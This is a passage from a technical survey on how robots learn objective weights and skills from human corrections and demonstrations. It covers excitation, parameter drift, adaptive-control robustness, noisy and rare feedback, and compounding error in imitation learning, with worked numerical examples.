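φ_t φ_tᵀ + φ_{t+1} φ_{t+1}ᵀ + … + φ_{t+N−1} φ_{t+N−1}ᵀ ⪰ ε I

Each term is an outer product, a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th feature change times the j-th. I is the identity matrix, and ⪰ means that the left side minus the right side has no negative eigenvalues. Equivalently, for every vector v of length 1 in the space of weights, the values of (φ·v)² must add up to at least ε over every window.

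With the laptop beside the pitcher, every outer product is a two-by-two matrix of ones. Their total in the direction (1, −1), which represents the difference between the weights, stays zero however many pushes there are.

If the laptop is instead on the far side of the cup's path, a push away from the pitcher brings the cup closer to the laptop, and φ = (1, −1). One push in each scene makes the sum 2I. An estimate that was stuck at (0.5, 0.5) then moves to (0.75, 0.25), then to (0.875, 0.125), and continues towards (1, 0).

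The Lyapunov function shows why this works. Under this proportional teacher, each step changes V = ‖e‖² by

−α (2 − α‖φ‖²)(φ·e)²

If α‖φ‖² stays below 2, the error never grows, but it shrinks only when φ·e is not zero. Persistent excitation stops φ·e from staying near zero while the error is large. If the feature changes are also bounded, V shrinks by at least a fixed fraction over each window, whereas a falling error alone does not guarantee any minimum rate.

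### Drift and bursting

Without excitation, the difference between the weights can also get worse. Suppose the robot measures each feature change with an independent random error of about 0.1. The person's pushes keep correcting the sum of the weights, which typically stays within about 0.04 of its true value. Nothing corrects the difference, so its errors accumulate. With α = 0.25, they typically reach 0.35 after 100 updates and 0.7 after 400, even though the arm still carries the cup correctly past the laptop and pitcher.

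In 1985, Brian Anderson described how this kind of drift causes repeated episodes of violent oscillation in adaptive controllers, which control engineers call *bursting*. During a long period of steady operation, the data barely vary and the controller's parameters wander. The output looks normal until the parameters reach values that make the feedback loop unstable, and then it oscillates. The oscillation produces varied data, which bring the parameters back to good values. The output then calms down and the drift begins again.

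The same could happen to the arm. If its weights drift to (3, −2), they still add up to 1. But the laptop and pitcher can't occupy the same spot, so their clearances can differ, and wherever they do, the weight of −2 rewards the planner for steering towards the laptop. The person then has to push hard, and only then do the pushes carry information about the difference. This is an inference from the shared equations, and no one has observed it in the studies of human teachers discussed so far.

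### Different costs, same behaviour

Even varied data can leave a person's objective undetermined. Suppose someone steers an object along two independent axes and directly controls its speed on each. On each axis, they try to minimise the total over time of q times the squared distance from the target plus r times the squared speed. Their best policy is to move towards the target at a speed of √(q/r) times the remaining distance, so the data determine only the ratio q/r on each axis, not q and r separately.

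Let q and r both be 1 on the first axis. On the second axis, q = r = 1 and q = r = 100 produce exactly the same motion. With the larger values, the person cares a hundred times as much about the second axis as about the first, but a robot could not learn this from watching the task, however long it watched. It would need this information if a later task forced it to trade accuracy on one axis for accuracy on the other.

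Inverse reinforcement learning means working out costs from behaviour. In *Nonuniqueness and Convergence to Equivalent Solutions in Observer-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Town, Morrison and Kamalapurkar (2022) studied it for linear systems with quadratic costs. They note that ambiguity about which costs explain the behaviour arises naturally in systems made of separate parts, such as linearised aircraft models, where longitudinal motion separates from lateral motion.

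An *observer* is an algorithm that estimates a hidden state by running a model alongside the real system and correcting the model when its predictions miss. Town and colleagues treat the expert's unknown costs as part of the hidden state. Their learner knows the system's equations and sees the expert's control inputs and some measurements. If the expert acts optimally, two equations link each state to the action taken there, and both are linear in the unknown numbers. Each stored moment therefore adds rows to a linear system DW = d, where W lists the unknowns. The learner then changes W at the rate

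K Dᵀ (d − DW)

where K can be any positive definite matrix, meaning a symmetric matrix whose eigenvalues are all positive.

An earlier version of this observer inverted DᵀD, which is possible only if the equations have a single solution. The new version avoids the inversion, and its proof uses a different Lyapunov function, ½‖d − DW‖², which measures how badly the estimated costs explain the expert's actions, whereas ‖θ* − θ‖² measures distance to one true value. The first function falls to zero, and the estimate reaches an *equivalent solution*, a set of costs whose optimal policy is the expert's. The initial guess determines which solution it reaches.

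The data must be rich enough that the stored states span the whole state space and their outer products span all symmetric matrices. With three state variables, this requires data from at least six suitably different moments. The equations must also have at least one solution. The learner can check these conditions while it runs. If it also has to estimate the states, the guarantee weakens to approximate equivalence, and the expert's motion must stay varied for long enough.

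In a simulation with 14 unknowns, Town and colleagues added 20 sine waves to the expert's input to vary the data. They also gave the learner the waves so that it could subtract them. The learned policy approached the expert's, but the learned costs still differed from the true ones. When they altered the system so that only one solution existed, the same learner found the true costs.

The expert in these tests was an optimal controller, but people do not act optimally, and shaking a robot arm to get better data would interfere with the teaching. An equivalent solution also guarantees the right behaviour only in the system where the expert demonstrated it, as the two axes show.

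### Wishes the robot has no feature for

If the robot lacks a feature for what the person wants, no weights on its existing features are right. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu and colleagues give the example of someone who pushes a robot's arm down to keep a cup near the table, but the robot has no feature for distance from the table. An ordinary learner attributes the push to whichever known features happened to change.

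Their method starts from a common model of human choice:

P(u_H | θ, β) ∝ exp(−β C_θ(u_H))

Here C_θ is the cost of the person's action under hypothesis θ, and β is how strongly people favour low-cost actions. At β = 0 they act at random, and at very high β they almost always choose the lowest-cost action. Designers usually fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues have the robot keep a joint belief over θ and β. They interpret β as the robot's confidence that it understands the situation.

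In an example with made-up numbers, the person can make four possible pushes and the robot has two hypotheses about θ. Each hypothesis gives a different push a cost of 0 and the other three a cost of 1. The robot initially considers β equally likely to be 0 or 3. If the person makes a push that neither hypothesis favours, the probability of β = 3 falls from 0.5 to 0.15, and the belief about θ doesn't change. If the person makes a push that one hypothesis favours, the probability of β = 3 rises to 0.65, and the probability of that hypothesis rises from 0.5 to 0.79.

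A low β can also mean that the person is clumsy, and one push is not enough to tell which explanation is right. Bobu and colleagues also point out the opposite error. A robot with many hypotheses can usually find one that explains any single push fairly well, and so mistakes a missing feature for slight noise. Only a large and varied set of inputs would reveal that no hypothesis explains them all. Each added feature therefore makes a missing one harder to detect, and it also adds a direction that the person's corrections have to cover.

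The one-at-a-time rule of Losey and colleagues handles ambiguous pushes by assuming that each push is meant to change a single feature. The robot compares the measured change in all the features with the change that a push aimed at each feature would produce, chooses the most likely feature, and updates only that feature's weight. The person can correct a different feature at the next timestep.

The rule works when one feature changes much more than the others. When the laptop stands beside the pitcher, the changes are equal and give no basis for choosing between the features. The estimate could end at the correct (1, 0) or at the wrong (0, 1), which gives the same path until someone moves the laptop. If the list of features leaves out what the person wants, the rule still assigns the push to a listed feature, although this makes only one weight wrong.

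### Corrections that cut away part of the parameter space

To avoid the overshooting that hard pushes cause, Jin and colleagues discard the strength of each push and use only its direction. They assume that each correction a satisfies

−∇J(θ*) · a > 0

where J(θ*) is the cost of the robot's motion by the person's true weights, and the gradient is with respect to the robot's control inputs. In other words, a small enough change in the direction of a would improve the motion. Half of all directions qualify, however close the robot already is to the desired motion. The assumption need only hold for the average of several corrections, which leaves room for some mistakes.

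Because the cost is a weighted sum of features, the inequality is linear in θ*. The robot can therefore calculate a flat boundary in the space of weights, with θ* on one side. The boundary passes through the robot's current guess, because the robot's motion is already optimal for that guess and the gradient there is zero. The robot then discards the weights on the other side.

A guess near the edge of the remaining region risks cutting off only a sliver. The robot instead guesses the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the region. Each cut then removes at least 1/r of the volume, where r is the number of weights. If every weight starts between −R and R, the volume falls to (2ε)^r or less after at most

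K = r ln(R/ε) / −ln(1 − 1/r)

corrections, where ε now stands for the desired accuracy. For the pendulum, with r = 4, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, this gives 55.

A region can have almost no volume and still be long, so a small ε doesn't guarantee that the guess is close to θ*, although Jin and colleagues interpret ε as an indication of that distance. With the laptop beside the pitcher, each correction shows only whether the sum of the two weights is too high or too low. All the cuts are parallel and leave a thin strip along which the difference between the weights remains almost unknown. The finite bound on the number of corrections therefore doesn't remove the need for excitation.

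In the pendulum simulation, the directional rule found the true weights at all three push sizes, so the corrections contained enough information to learn them. The pushing rule failed to use that information.

Jin and colleagues also had 17 volunteers use a keyboard to teach a simulated arm to avoid an obstacle and a simulated quadrotor to fly through a gate. With the directional rule, the volunteers succeeded in 98% of rounds with the arm and 94% with the quadrotor, compared with 80% and 82% with the pushing rule. Successful rounds took an average of three to four corrections with the directional rule and 11 or 12 with the pushing rule. The experiment may have put the pushing rule at a disadvantage, because it used the length of a key press to represent the force of a push. A round counted as successful if the motion was right, which usually happens well before the weights settle.

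### Learning safety limits by cutting

*Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same cuts to learn a safety constraint. The robot uses model predictive control (MPC), in which it plans a short way ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. The person is supposed to intervene while the robot is still within the limits they consider safe, and their average correction must lower a combined cost that gives safety more weight as the robot nears those limits. Each intervention yields two cuts, one from its direction and one from the fact that the current plan is still safe.

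Xie and colleagues also replace the single true value with a set of acceptable ones that contains a small ball. Valid cuts never remove any of the ball, so the remaining region can't shrink to a thin strip. Its volume also can't fall below the ball's, so the robot must reach an acceptable guess within a fixed number of corrections. The person has to meet a stricter condition, though, because their average correction must point the right way for every value in the ball.

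Here "acceptable" means the person is satisfied with the motion they see. In one experiment, 15 people taught a simulated drone to fly through a gate and succeeded in 89% of trials. All the targets were higher than the gate, so the drone was always climbing and people mostly corrected it near the top edge. The learned boundary matched the gate's top edge but not its bottom edge. Xie and colleagues expect the drone to fail if the target is below the gate. They recommend varying the tasks so that people make corrections along the whole boundary.

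The method can also flag when a person wants behaviour that requires weights outside the robot's range. If the initial box of weights contains no acceptable value, the cuts push the guess towards the edge of the box, and the robot reports a problem if the guess ends up there. In a simulation where one true weight was 1 but the box only went up to 0.8, the robot stopped after the seventh correction. This tested only an out-of-range weight, so it doesn't show that the method would detect a missing feature.

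A wrong cut can permanently remove the true value. Wrong corrections were the main cause of failure in the user studies, including one trial in which someone mistakenly sent the drone up at the start. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same weakness when people rank pairs of motions instead of correcting them. Its method groups the rankings into batches, uses a vote within each batch to decide where to cut, and cuts conservatively so that some false rankings do not remove the true reward.

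### Moving the objects instead of the arm

Varying the tasks can separate features that change together, and letting the person move the objects can also do this. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) proposes replaying the robot's motion unchanged while the person rearranges the scene until the motion becomes acceptable. Since the motion stays the same, only the moved object can explain why it became acceptable.

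In the example with two weights, moving the pitcher away from the path changes the pitcher's clearance but not the laptop's, so φ = (1, 0). An estimate that starts at (0, 0) then goes straight to the true weights. If the person sometimes pushes the arm and sometimes moves the pitcher, the corrections together cover both directions.

Ngui and colleagues' system, FERRET, can also learn a feature the robot lacked. The person provides a series of scenes that runs from bad to acceptable, and a neural network learns a feature whose value falls along the series. In the most successful version, the network's input is the position of the robot's hand relative to each object. Moving a laptop to the left then changes the input in the same way as moving the hand to the right, and the network can learn from both.

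The researchers tested this with a robot that had to avoid a laptop but not the cup next to it. When the robot moved, every version learned to avoid the area around both objects. When the laptop moved instead, the version given relative positions learned a feature close to the correct one. Two versions that had to learn the relations between objects avoided too wide an area, and an older method that FERRET builds on failed to connect the feature with the laptop at all.

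Scene edits can also express preferences about the objects themselves, such as keeping a cup away from a laptop, which no arm movement would convey. But the researchers made all the edits and knew which object had to move. They have not yet studied whether ordinary users, given the choice, would move the relevant object or just push the arm.

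## Noisy, rare and changing human feedback

A person who pushes a robot arm the right way on average will still sometimes push too hard or too softly. They may also correct the arm only occasionally, or change their mind about where a cup should go. An estimate learned from this feedback never settles exactly on the true value θ*, so the analysis has to establish how far from θ* it can end up.

### Bounded disturbances and bounded errors

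Take the single weight on clearance again, with a person who pushes in proportion to the robot's error. Each push now gives the robot a noisy reading y of the weight the person wants, and the estimate moves a fraction α of the way towards it:

θ' = θ + α(y − θ)

Write y = θ* + w, where w is the disturbance in that reading. The error e = θ* − θ then follows

e' = (1 − α)e − αw

If α lies between 0 and 1 and the disturbance never exceeds W in size, the error after t updates satisfies

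|e_t| ≤ (1 − α)^t |e_0| + W

The effect of the starting error fades, and what remains is no larger than the largest disturbance. Control engineers call a system *input-to-state stable* if it has a bound of this kind:

size of error at time t ≤ β(size of starting error, t) + γ(largest disturbance)

Here β falls to zero over time, and γ is zero when there is no disturbance and increases with the size of the disturbance. A bounded disturbance therefore produces a bounded error, and without a disturbance the error falls to zero over time.

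In *Remarks on input to state stability of perturbed gradient flows*, Sontag (2021) proved this property for gradient descent with an inaccurate gradient. The motivating problem was a controller that tunes itself through experiments on a physical system. If the gradient errors are bounded, small or vanishing, so is the final error. The main condition is that the loss rises without limit towards the edge of the allowed region, which stops the estimate from leaving it. The proportional teacher fits this description because the robot descends the loss ½(θ* − θ)² and the person's noise is an error in its gradient.

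For many costs, gradient errors are harmless only if they are small enough. *Small-Disturbance Input-to-State Stability of Perturbed Gradient Flows* (Cui, Jiang and Sontag, 2023) covers this case in continuous time, and *Perturbed Gradient Descent Algorithms are Small-Disturbance Input-to-State Stable* (Cui, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to discrete steps. Both results require the slope of the cost to be at least a(J − J*), where J − J* is the height above the minimum and a is an increasing function. If the steps are short enough and no gradient error exceeds E, the cost ends up within a⁻¹(2E) of its minimum. For the single weight, this bound is |e| ≤ 2E, twice the bound from the direct calculation.

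Cui and colleagues also give an example that fails the condition:

x' = x − 2x/(1 + x²) + w

Without a disturbance, x converges to zero from any starting point, but the pull towards zero weakens with distance. If the disturbance w stays at 0.2, x returns to near zero when it starts at 9 but moves away forever when it starts at 10. A robot that gives less weight to more surprising pushes could have the same weakness. A slight but steady bias in the pushes might then make a badly wrong estimate even worse.

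### Noise and lag

The bound W covers the worst case, in which every reading is wrong by W in the same direction. Random errors partly cancel. Suppose the errors are independent with standard deviation σ, and the person's true value rises by d at each step. The error is now a tracking error, the gap between the estimate and a moving true value:

e' = (1 − α)e + d − αw

Once the system has settled, the average error ē must satisfy ē = (1 − α)ē + d, which gives a lag of

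ē = d/α

The variance v must satisfy v = (1 − α)²v + α²σ², which gives

v = ασ²/(2 − α)

A larger α shortens the lag but lets in more noise. The table shows this effect for σ = 0.5 and d = 0.02. Its last column combines the lag and noise as a root mean square.

| α | Lag | Standard deviation from noise | Combined tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
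| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The best α here is about 0.17. If the person's wish changed a tenth as fast, the best α would be about 0.04. A designer needs some idea of both σ and d, but a few pushes are not enough to estimate them, because an unexpected push could be a slip or a change of mind.

Sudden changes of mind are harder for the robot to follow. Each update removes a fraction α of the gap between the robot's estimate and what the person now wants, so closing nine tenths of it takes 11 updates at α = 0.2 and 45 at α = 0.05. People teaching a robot arm seldom give that many corrections.

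StROL's trained correction term lets it move its estimate further on each push. VT-Collab describes a simulation in which teachers gave two corrections for one task and then three for another. According to the laboratory's summary, which plots the result without giving numbers, the teachers conveyed their wishes more efficiently with StROL than with the other rules. Both tasks came from the prior Mehta and colleagues used in training, so the network had already learned to move the estimate towards either one. The test does not cover a gradual change or a new wish outside the prior.

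### Why averaging does not remove bias

If a person always pushes a little too far, so that every reading is 0.3 too high on top of its random error, the estimate settles around θ* + 0.3 for every choice of α. Averaging 100 readings cuts the random error from 0.5 to 0.05 but does not reduce the 0.3 bias.

No learning rule can correct this from the pushes alone, because a careful person who wants a weight of 1.3 and a heavy-handed person who wants 1.0 produce the same pushes. The robot needs other information, such as the model of a biased teacher that a designer can supply when training StROL. A designer could also ask the person to teach a path that the robot already knows, and measure how far the corrections overshoot.

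### Scaling up rare feedback

If the person corrects the robot at each timestep with probability p, the average lag grows to d/(αp), because the true value keeps moving between corrections. With α = 0.2, d = 0.02 and p = 0.05, the lag is 2, compared with 0.1 when the person corrects the robot at every step. An apparent fix is to multiply each correction by 1/p, so that the estimate moves as far on average as it would with feedback at every step.

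Vastola (2026), in *On the Stability of Learning*, shows how this repair can fail. The paper is about neural learning and involves no robots or human teachers. It models synapses that receive error signals at random moments, with each signal scaled up to make the average change correct. For a single weight w with target w*, let the cost be (s/2)(w − w*)², where s measures how steeply the cost curves, and let ρ be the arrival rate of the signals, measured relative to the speed of learning. Each arrival changes the error e = w − w* to

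e' = (1 − s/ρ)e

The error shrinks only if 1 − s/ρ lies between −1 and 1, so the arrival rate must satisfy

ρ > s/2

With s = 1 and ρ = 0.4, which is below the critical arrival rate, each arrival multiplies the error by −1.5, making it larger and flipping its sign. The average error over many runs still converges to zero, because runs with an even number of arrivals cancel runs with an odd number. If the error starts at 1, then after ten units of learning time the average error is about 0.00005, but the root mean square error is 12.

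Learning is also unreliable just above the threshold. If the signals are noisy, the variance settles at a level proportional to 1/(ρ − s/2), so it is very large when ρ is close to s/2. When Vastola trained a small two-layer network, learning still looked unstable at 1.2 and 1.3 times the critical rate and became smooth at twice the critical rate.

For the robot, the same calculation gives p > α/2. With α = 0.2, the person must respond to more than one timestep in ten. At p = 0.05, the scaled step is 4, so each correction multiplies the error by −3 and learning is unstable. Without the scaling, each correction multiplies the error by 0.8, however long the robot has waited for it, and learning is slow but stable.

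Vastola examines several ways to lower the critical rate. A constant pull of strength ℓ towards zero lowers it to s²/(2(s + ℓ)), but the weight then settles closer to zero than it should. Averaging recent signals slows learning, and it lowers the critical rate only when combined with such a pull.

A designer can also cap the scaled step at 1, so that the robot adopts the latest reading. At p = 0.05 this reduces the lag from 2 to 0.4, but the estimate then has the full noise of a single reading, 0.5. The robot needs more feedback to reduce both lag and noise.

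### Asking for help when the expert changes

*Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) introduces ConformalDAgger, a system that asks for feedback when it is needed. It extends DAgger, which retrains a robot's policy on the actions an expert recommends in situations the robot has reached. ConformalDAgger adds a running measure of how far the robot's proposed action may be from the expert's.

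The robot puts an interval of half-width q around each action it proposes. Sometimes it receives a label, meaning the action the expert would take at that moment. It then updates the width:

q' = q + (η/p)(miss − m)

Here "miss" is 1 if the label fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside, m is the desired miss rate, η is a step size, and p is the probability of receiving a label. Without a label, q stays the same. With m = 0.1, a miss widens the interval nine times as much as a hit narrows it, so the width stays steady on average when one label in ten falls outside. The full method keeps separate upper and lower widths for each component of the action.

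This update contains the same factor 1/p that makes Vastola's learner unstable, but here it does not cause runaway growth, because the size of the change depends on whether the label fell outside the interval, not on how far outside it fell. The width can overshoot its normal range by at most one step, but that step can be large. When Zhao and colleagues tested the update on share prices with labels for a tenth of the timesteps, large step sizes produced much wider intervals with the factor 1/p than without it.

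With a constant η, the guarantee after T timesteps is

|actual miss rate − m| ≤ B/(ηT) + 1/(pT)

where B is the largest possible difference between the robot's action and the expert's. The expert may change strategy at any time. Take B = 1, η = 0.1 and T = 100. If p = 0.2, the bound is 0.15, so a robot that aims for a miss rate of 10% could have one of 25%. If p = 0.02, the bound is 0.6 and guarantees almost nothing. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real deployments are short. Their algorithm also resets the widths at the start of each episode, so T cannot build up from one episode to the next.

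They state the bound for every run, but their proof averages over the random arrival of labels. In a run with no labels, q never changes and every action could miss. The proof also assumes that the chance of a label depends on the situation and the past, but not on whether the robot's current action is wrong. People who mainly step in to stop mistakes would violate this assumption, and the observed miss rate would be higher than the true one. In the experiments, random draws determined when the expert gave unrequested labels.

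The robot asks for help when the interval's overall size exceeds a threshold. Only labels can widen the interval, so a robot below the threshold needs some labels it didn't request before it can detect that the expert has changed.

In simulation, a robot learned to carry a cup to a goal chosen by an expert, who switched goals partway through a series of 15 episodes. In the episode of the switch, ConformalDAgger raised the expert's share of the timesteps from about 20% to 60%. EnsembleDAgger, which measures disagreement among several trained copies of the policy, stayed near 30%. ConformalDAgger's miss rate peaked at 0.4 and settled at 0.2, while EnsembleDAgger's peaked at 1.0 and settled at 0.4. ConformalDAgger's retrained policy also matched the expert sooner. When the goal moved in three stages, ConformalDAgger used more expert help than EnsembleDAgger only at the second stage, but again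 had the lower miss rate. The two performed about equally well when the expert stayed the same or only the robot's starting position changed.

With the threshold at half the chosen value, both methods requested help 70–80% of the time before anything had changed. At three times the chosen value, ConformalDAgger could fail to request help at all.

Zhao and colleagues also used 50 demonstrations of straight strokes to teach a real robot arm to wipe a line off a whiteboard. The expert then switched to a zigzag. The robot requested much more help with ConformalDAgger than with EnsembleDAgger, and its retrained policy produced a clearer zigzag. The researchers suggest that EnsembleDAgger missed the change because the old demonstrations varied little while the sponge was on the board. EnsembleDAgger relies on disagreement between copies of a policy, which is unlikely when they have all learned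 the same outdated motion.

### The Rohrs counterexample

In the examples so far, the noise does not depend on what the robot does. Annaswamy and Fradkov regard *unmodelled dynamics*, the parts of a system that the designer's model leaves out, as considerably harder to handle than bounded disturbances or changing parameters. Unmodelled dynamics cause errors that depend on the system's own motion and can grow with it, so the designer cannot bound them in advance.

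Rohrs and colleagues published the standard example in the 1980s. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013) simulates a version of it with one adjustable gain. The designer models the system as 2/(s + 1), where s now stands for differentiation with respect to time. In this model, the output approaches twice its input over a few seconds. The real system also contains a fast, heavily damped component, 229/(s² + 30s + 229), which looks harmless. The correct gain for the modelled system is −1.

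The command is 0.3 + 1.85 sin(16.1t), which oscillates about two and a half times a second. At that frequency the modelled system would lag its input by slightly less than 90 degrees, but the real one lags by 180 degrees, so its output falls when its input rises. Because the adaptation rule relies on the model, it gradually moves the gain the wrong way. The feedback loop becomes unstable if the gain falls below about −17. Starting from −0.65, the gain took 23 minutes to drift to −16.7, where the researchers had set a limit. When they removed the limit, the whole system became unstable.

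A test lasting a few minutes could have missed the problem, and so could a test with a slower command. With 0.3 + 2 sin(8t), the gain never reached the region where the limit takes effect. Persistent excitation does not solve the problem either, because this command varies constantly but at a frequency where the model is wrong.

In robot learning, a person's reaction time could be the missing component, because a late push may have the wrong sign by the time it arrives. *Adaptive Control* lists a known delay among the assumptions of the ideal case, but a robot has no exact value for its teacher's reaction time.

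### Dead zones, projection and leakage

Even a bounded disturbance can make an adaptive parameter grow without limit. Karafyllis and Krstic (2024), in *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control*, give an example in which the parameter rises at a rate proportional to the square of the system's output, so it can never fall. A persistent disturbance keeps the output away from zero, and the parameter keeps rising. Three common remedies each give up some accuracy or require extra knowledge.

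A *dead zone* switches learning off while the error is small, so that noise alone cannot move the parameter. *Contraction Metrics in Adaptive Nonlinear Control* (2019) shows that the error then converges only to the edge of the zone. With a dead zone of 0.3, the robot arm would ignore any push that implies a smaller change in the weight. Needless nudges would no longer disturb a nearly correct estimate, but the person could not make fine adjustments. The designer must also know roughly how large the noise is, because the drift continues if the zone is too narrow, and real corrections are ignored if it is too wide.

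*Projection* keeps the parameter inside a fixed range. According to *Classical Discrete-Time Adaptive Control Revisited* (2017), this typically keeps the system's state bounded under bounded noise and tolerates some unmodelled dynamics. The limit at 16.7 in the Rohrs example is a projection, which prevented the instability but left the gain at nearly 17 times its correct value. The range has to include every plausible true value, and Hussain and colleagues also require the feedback loop to be stable with the gain held at the limit. Some systems have no range that meets both conditions. In robot learning, a person can never teach the robot a wish that lies outside the range.

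*Leakage* pulls the parameter back towards zero by a small fraction at every step. In Karafyllis and Krstic's example, this keeps the parameter bounded, but the output no longer settles at its target, even without a disturbance. With their numbers, it can settle 0.31 away. This offset depends on the unknown parameter, so the designer cannot calculate it beforehand.

For the clearance weight, the learning rule with leakage is

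θ' = θ + α(y − θ) − ℓθ

With α = 0.2, ℓ = 0.02 and a true value of 1, the estimate settles at 0.91. The leak also continues when the person gives no feedback. If they stop pushing because the path looks right, the robot loses half of the learned weight in about 35 timesteps, and they have to teach it again. But leakage also limits drift when the data lack variety. In the example with the laptop beside the pitcher, the error in the difference between the two weights kept growing. A 2% leak at each update would hold the random part of that error to about 0.18.

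Karafyllis and Krstic also describe a controller that combines a dead zone with an update rate that falls as the gain grows. It eventually brings the output within a chosen distance of its target, whatever the unknown parameter is. The guarantee doesn't cover the parameter estimate, which can stay wrong. That is acceptable for an autopilot, which only has to fly the aircraft, but a robot that carries its learned weights into a new task also needs those weights to be right.

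## How small errors in a copied skill grow or die out

A robot that has finished learning can still drift from what people demonstrated, as the air-hockey arm does when the puck arrives at an unfamiliar angle. *Covariate shift* is the difference between the states the robot saw in training and those it encounters in use. *Compounding error* is the growth in the robot's mistakes when each one increases that shift. The state to analyse in this motion loop is the robot's deviation from the demonstrated motion.

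### The error equation

Let the robot move according to x' = f(x, u) and choose its actions with a policy u = π(x). Let x̄ be the demonstrated state at the same moment, and let e = x − x̄ be the deviation. If the policy reproduces the demonstrated action at x̄, the next deviation is

e' = f(x, π(x)) − f(x̄, π(x̄))

For a small e, first derivatives give a good approximation:

e' = (∂f/∂x + ∂f/∂u · ∂π/∂x) e

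The term ∂f/∂x describes how physics changes the deviation if the robot's actions stay the same, and the product describes the effect of the policy's reaction. If the matrix in brackets is constant, small deviations die out exactly when all its eigenvalues have magnitudes below 1.

In the system x' = 1.1x + u, a demonstrator wants to hold x at zero. Without correction, a deviation from zero grows by 10% at each step. If the demonstrator responds with u = −0.3x, the deviation shrinks by 20% at each step. A copy that responds with only u = −0.05x lets the deviation grow by 5% at each step, so it is about eleven times as large after 50 steps.

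Near x = 0 the two policies choose almost the same action. At x = 0.01 the human's action is −0.003 and the copy's is −0.0005. Behaviour cloning minimises the squared difference between such actions, which is about 0.000006 here, so the copy looks nearly perfect on the demonstrations. But stability depends on the slope ∂π/∂x, and a skilled demonstrator who stays near x = 0 provides little evidence about that slope.

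When the demonstration is a moving path, the matrix changes from step to step, and checking the eigenvalues at each step is no longer enough to show that errors die out. Suppose one matrix turns a deviation of (1, 0) into (0, 2) and erases the second component, while another turns (0, 1) into (2, 0) and erases the first. Either matrix alone removes any deviation within two steps, and all the eigenvalues are zero. If the two matrices alternate, beginning with the first, a deviation of (1, 0) doubles at every step.

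### Penalising unstable policies during training

Stable-BC adds the eigenvalue condition to behaviour cloning. Mehta and colleagues work in continuous time, where stability requires eigenvalues with negative real parts. If the robot has a model of its surroundings, it can compute the matrix A for its own deviation and theirs together. It then trains its policy to minimise

Σ [ ‖u − π(x, y)‖² + λ Σ max(0, Re σᵢ) ]

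where the outer sum runs over the demonstrations, y is the state of the surroundings, σᵢ are the eigenvalues of A, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Without such a model, the robot can compute only two blocks of the matrix. A₁ describes how the robot's own deviation affects its motion, and A₂ describes how a deviation in the surroundings affects that motion. In air hockey the policy sets the paddle's velocity, so A₁ is ∂π/∂x and A₂ is ∂π/∂y. The training penalises unstable eigenvalues of A₁ and the size of A₂. If A₂ were zero, an unfamiliar puck state could not disturb the paddle, because the policy would ignore the puck. The penalty weights therefore have to balance stability against doing the task.

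The formula that Mehta and colleagues derive for the model-free case is weaker than the result it supports. If the surroundings deviate by at most ε, their limit on the robot's deviation is

‖A₂‖ε(e^{‖A₁‖t} − 1) / ‖A₁‖

This bound grows exponentially with time even when A₁ is stable, because the derivation uses the size of A₁ but not its sign. With A₁ = −2, A₂ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the bound after five seconds is about 1,100. Solving the equation directly gives a bound of 0.05 once the initial deviation has faded.

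The penalty also disappears once an eigenvalue's real part reaches zero, even though errors don't necessarily shrink at that point. Training applies the penalty only at demonstrated states and as one of several terms, so a trained policy may still violate the condition.

In simulation, Mehta and colleagues first taught a robot car to cross an intersection shared with a human driver. Over 100 trials, Stable-BC performed better on average than both ordinary behaviour cloning and CCIL, which generates extra training examples from a learned model of the dynamics. It kept this advantage when the other driver stopped making way and when the robot car started outside the demonstrated region. In a second simulation, a quadrotor flew past seven obstacles while random noise disturbed its actions. Stable-BC needed fewer demonstrations to fly reliably than behaviour cloning or DART, which disturbs the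 expert during data collection to record how the expert recovers.

In the air-hockey experiment, ten people each steered a real arm for about two and a half minutes. Mehta and colleagues trained separate policies on 15, 60 and 120 seconds of each person's data and counted consecutive successful hits, stopping at 25. Stable-BC made more hits than behaviour cloning at every amount of data (p < 0.05), and the overall effect of method was significant (F(1,9) = 19.03). With all ten people's data combined (20 minutes), the two methods did about equally well. Stable-BC did only marginally worse with two minutes of data than with 20. The penalty therefore seems to make up for some of the missing data, although Stable-BC's paddle also changed direction less often at every amount, including the full 20 minutes.

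### Motions that are stable by construction

Khansari-Zadeh and Billard's stable estimator of dynamical systems (SEDS) makes stability a hard constraint. It learns a field that assigns a velocity to every position, so the dynamical system is the robot's motion, and the stability argument doesn't involve the learning rule. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes the field as a mixture of Gaussian components whose parameters are constrained to make the target globally asymptotically stable. The robot therefore reaches the target from any starting position, even one far from the demonstrations.

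The conditions come from a quadratic Lyapunov function, and *Incremental Skill Learning of Stable Dynamical Systems* (2020) notes that they can contradict the demonstrations. If the function is the squared distance to the target, for example, the robot can never move away from the target, so it could not copy someone who first pulls a cup back to get it around a pitcher. The fitting procedure may also fail to find a solution, according to *Comparison of Motion Encoding Frameworks on Human Manipulation Actions* (2022).

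A motion can reach the target without following the demonstrated path. In *A Robust Task-Level Control Architecture for Learned Dynamical Systems* (2025), simulated pulses pushed SEDS motions off course. Adding a controller that steered them back to the intended path reduced the mismatch to 8% of that with SEDS alone. SEDS also requires as many inputs as outputs, so it cannot be used for the air-hockey policy, which has six inputs for the paddle and puck and two outputs for velocity.

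### Exponential errors in a stable system

In the example above, x grows without any action from the robot, so it may seem that compounding errors require an unstable system. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved otherwise. They require the system to satisfy a strong condition for any two starting states and any two sequences of actions:

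‖x_{t+1} − x̃_{t+1}‖ ≤ Cρᵗ‖x₁ − x̃₁‖ + Σ Cρ^{t−k}‖u_k − ũ_k‖

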